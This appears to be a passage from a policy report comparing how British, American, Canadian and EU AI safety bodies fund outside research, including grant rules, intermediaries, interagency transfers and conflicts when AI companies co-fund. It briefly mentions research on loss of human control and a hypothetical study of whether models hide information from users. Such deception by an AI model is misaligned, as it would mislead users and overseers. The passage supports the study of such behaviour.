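In 2025 the Commission published a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Its six parts covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, as well as software for testing AI agents. A bid on loss of control could have included a deception detector. An open-ended study of how false answers arise inside a model would have been a poor fit, because the AI Office was buying tools and advice for its own work. The team could have sought Horizon Europe funding for that study.

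The table compares the four bodies.

| | Britain's AISI | The US CAISI | Canada's institute | The EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Unit of DSIT | Centre within NIST | Part of the industry department | Part of the European Commission |
| Spending rules | The 1965 Act and Treasury controls | NIST's statute and federal grant or procurement rules | Federal rules on transfer payments | The EU budget and the Financial Regulation |
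| Who chooses outside projects | A selection board, for the Alignment Project | NIST officials, subject to political review | CIFAR, for researchers' own proposals | The Commission, after a tender |
| Who signs | DSIT or a co-funder | NIST | CIFAR | The Commission |
| Outside research | 60 Alignment Project awards and 20 systemic safety awards | No large grant programme of its own | Ten small projects in 2025, among others | A tender worth about €9 million in 2025 |

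### Paying an intermediary

In Canada's arrangement, CIFAR, which is outside government, chooses the projects. It can use its own reviewers and contacts, and it can work with scientists over several years without changing direction whenever an official changes jobs. The department has to justify only one large payment to CIFAR instead of dozens of small ones.

CIFAR must still spend public money for the agreed purpose and account for it, and Canada's Auditor General can examine how large recipients use federal funds. The access to information law covers the department's files but does not directly cover CIFAR's, so the public may find it harder to learn why a proposal failed.

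An American agency would gain less from this method. When a federal grant recipient passes some of the money to another organisation, the main conditions of the Uniform Guidance still apply, and the original recipient must monitor the work. In Britain, a university that shares a DSIT alignment grant with partners is responsible for recovering the money from them if DSIT asks for it back.

The government must also choose the intermediary, and it may do so with little competition. A direct payment to CIFAR is easy to defend if no other organisation could run the programme, but it also gives a few people at one non-profit a great deal of influence over a small field, in which applicants, reviewers and advisers often know one another.

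### Using another agency's powers

AISI's partnership with UKRI gave it access to an established system for reaching universities and businesses. A department that works through a partner also becomes subject to that partner's rules. For example, the Haldane principle applies if UKRI chooses the projects.

DSIT could instead give extra money to ARIA, which is exempt from procurement law, and hope that it funds the deception study. But ARIA's framework agreement protects its choice of projects, so DSIT could not be sure that it would. If DSIT could dictate the award, the department would be using ARIA's exemptions, and Parliament might reasonably ask why it had limited them to ARIA.

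American agencies have more formal ways of doing this. Under the Economy Act of 1932, one agency can pay another to do work or arrange a contract for it. NSF's founding statute also lets other agencies transfer research money to NSF, provided NSF uses it for the purpose Congress intended. CAISI could therefore send NSF $300,000 for research on testing AI models, and an NSF programme officer could award it to the deception team through an EAGER grant.

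The transfer would change who runs the process, but the money could still be spent only on the purpose for which Congress provided it. CAISI could not use NSF to fund research that NIST had no authority to support. It would also have to persuade an NSF officer that the study was worthwhile, then wait for NSF's approvals. DARPA could offer an other transaction agreement, but only if the project served a defence purpose. These routes are most useful when two agencies already want the same research and only one has a suitable programme.

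### When AI companies help to pay

The Alignment Project nearly doubled in size between its launch and its first awards, partly because private donors joined. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total, enough for 12 projects of average size. Private funders can also give things that DSIT would struggle to buy quickly, such as computing credits. In 2023, NSF also partnered with a private funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, to award $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems.

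The rules that apply depend on who funds a project. DSIT warns that its agreement covers only the projects it funds itself, and that other members of the group may use different terms. A payment made directly from a company to a university would not automatically be subject to Treasury approval or National Audit Office access. American law is stricter about conditions on donations. NSF may accept a donation only if the donor attaches no restriction except that it be used for one of NSF's general purposes, so a company could not legally give NSF money on condition that it avoided research critical of the company's products.

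Suppose the deception laboratory proposes to test whether OpenAI's models hide information from their users. OpenAI might welcome the results, or it might prefer to fund a study of another developer's models. Some Alignment Project funders could add their own scoring, so a company could in principle decline to fund the study even after AISI's panel had approved it. AISI could then pay for the study with public money, if it had enough left.

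The money could also affect what researchers publish. The AI Security Institute told applicants that restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and advised them to ask the funder before releasing results. Some restrictions are justified because a paper might reveal how to make a model dangerous. But a company might also want to delay a paper because it is embarrassing. Before signing, a university could reduce that risk by insisting on a fixed period for security checks and a right to publish afterwards.

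Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute said its expert advisers would guide the programme's direction and research focus. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, but DSIT's press release gives only his university post. This does not show that either adviser influenced an award. Under the published process, a separate selection board was responsible for the final decisions, and OpenAI's contribution became public only on the day of the awards, long after AISI had set the research priorities. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the programme from the start, so they had more opportunity to comment on those priorities.

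AISI has a further conflict of interest because it tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic while those companies support a programme it runs. It also relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and would still do so even if it returned every donation. DSIT's standard agreement requires universities to manage their conflicts of interest, but it does not bind the companies, which are not parties to it. DSIT could address part of the problem by publishing which funder paid for each project, which projects a funder declined after the panel had approved them, and any limits on publication.
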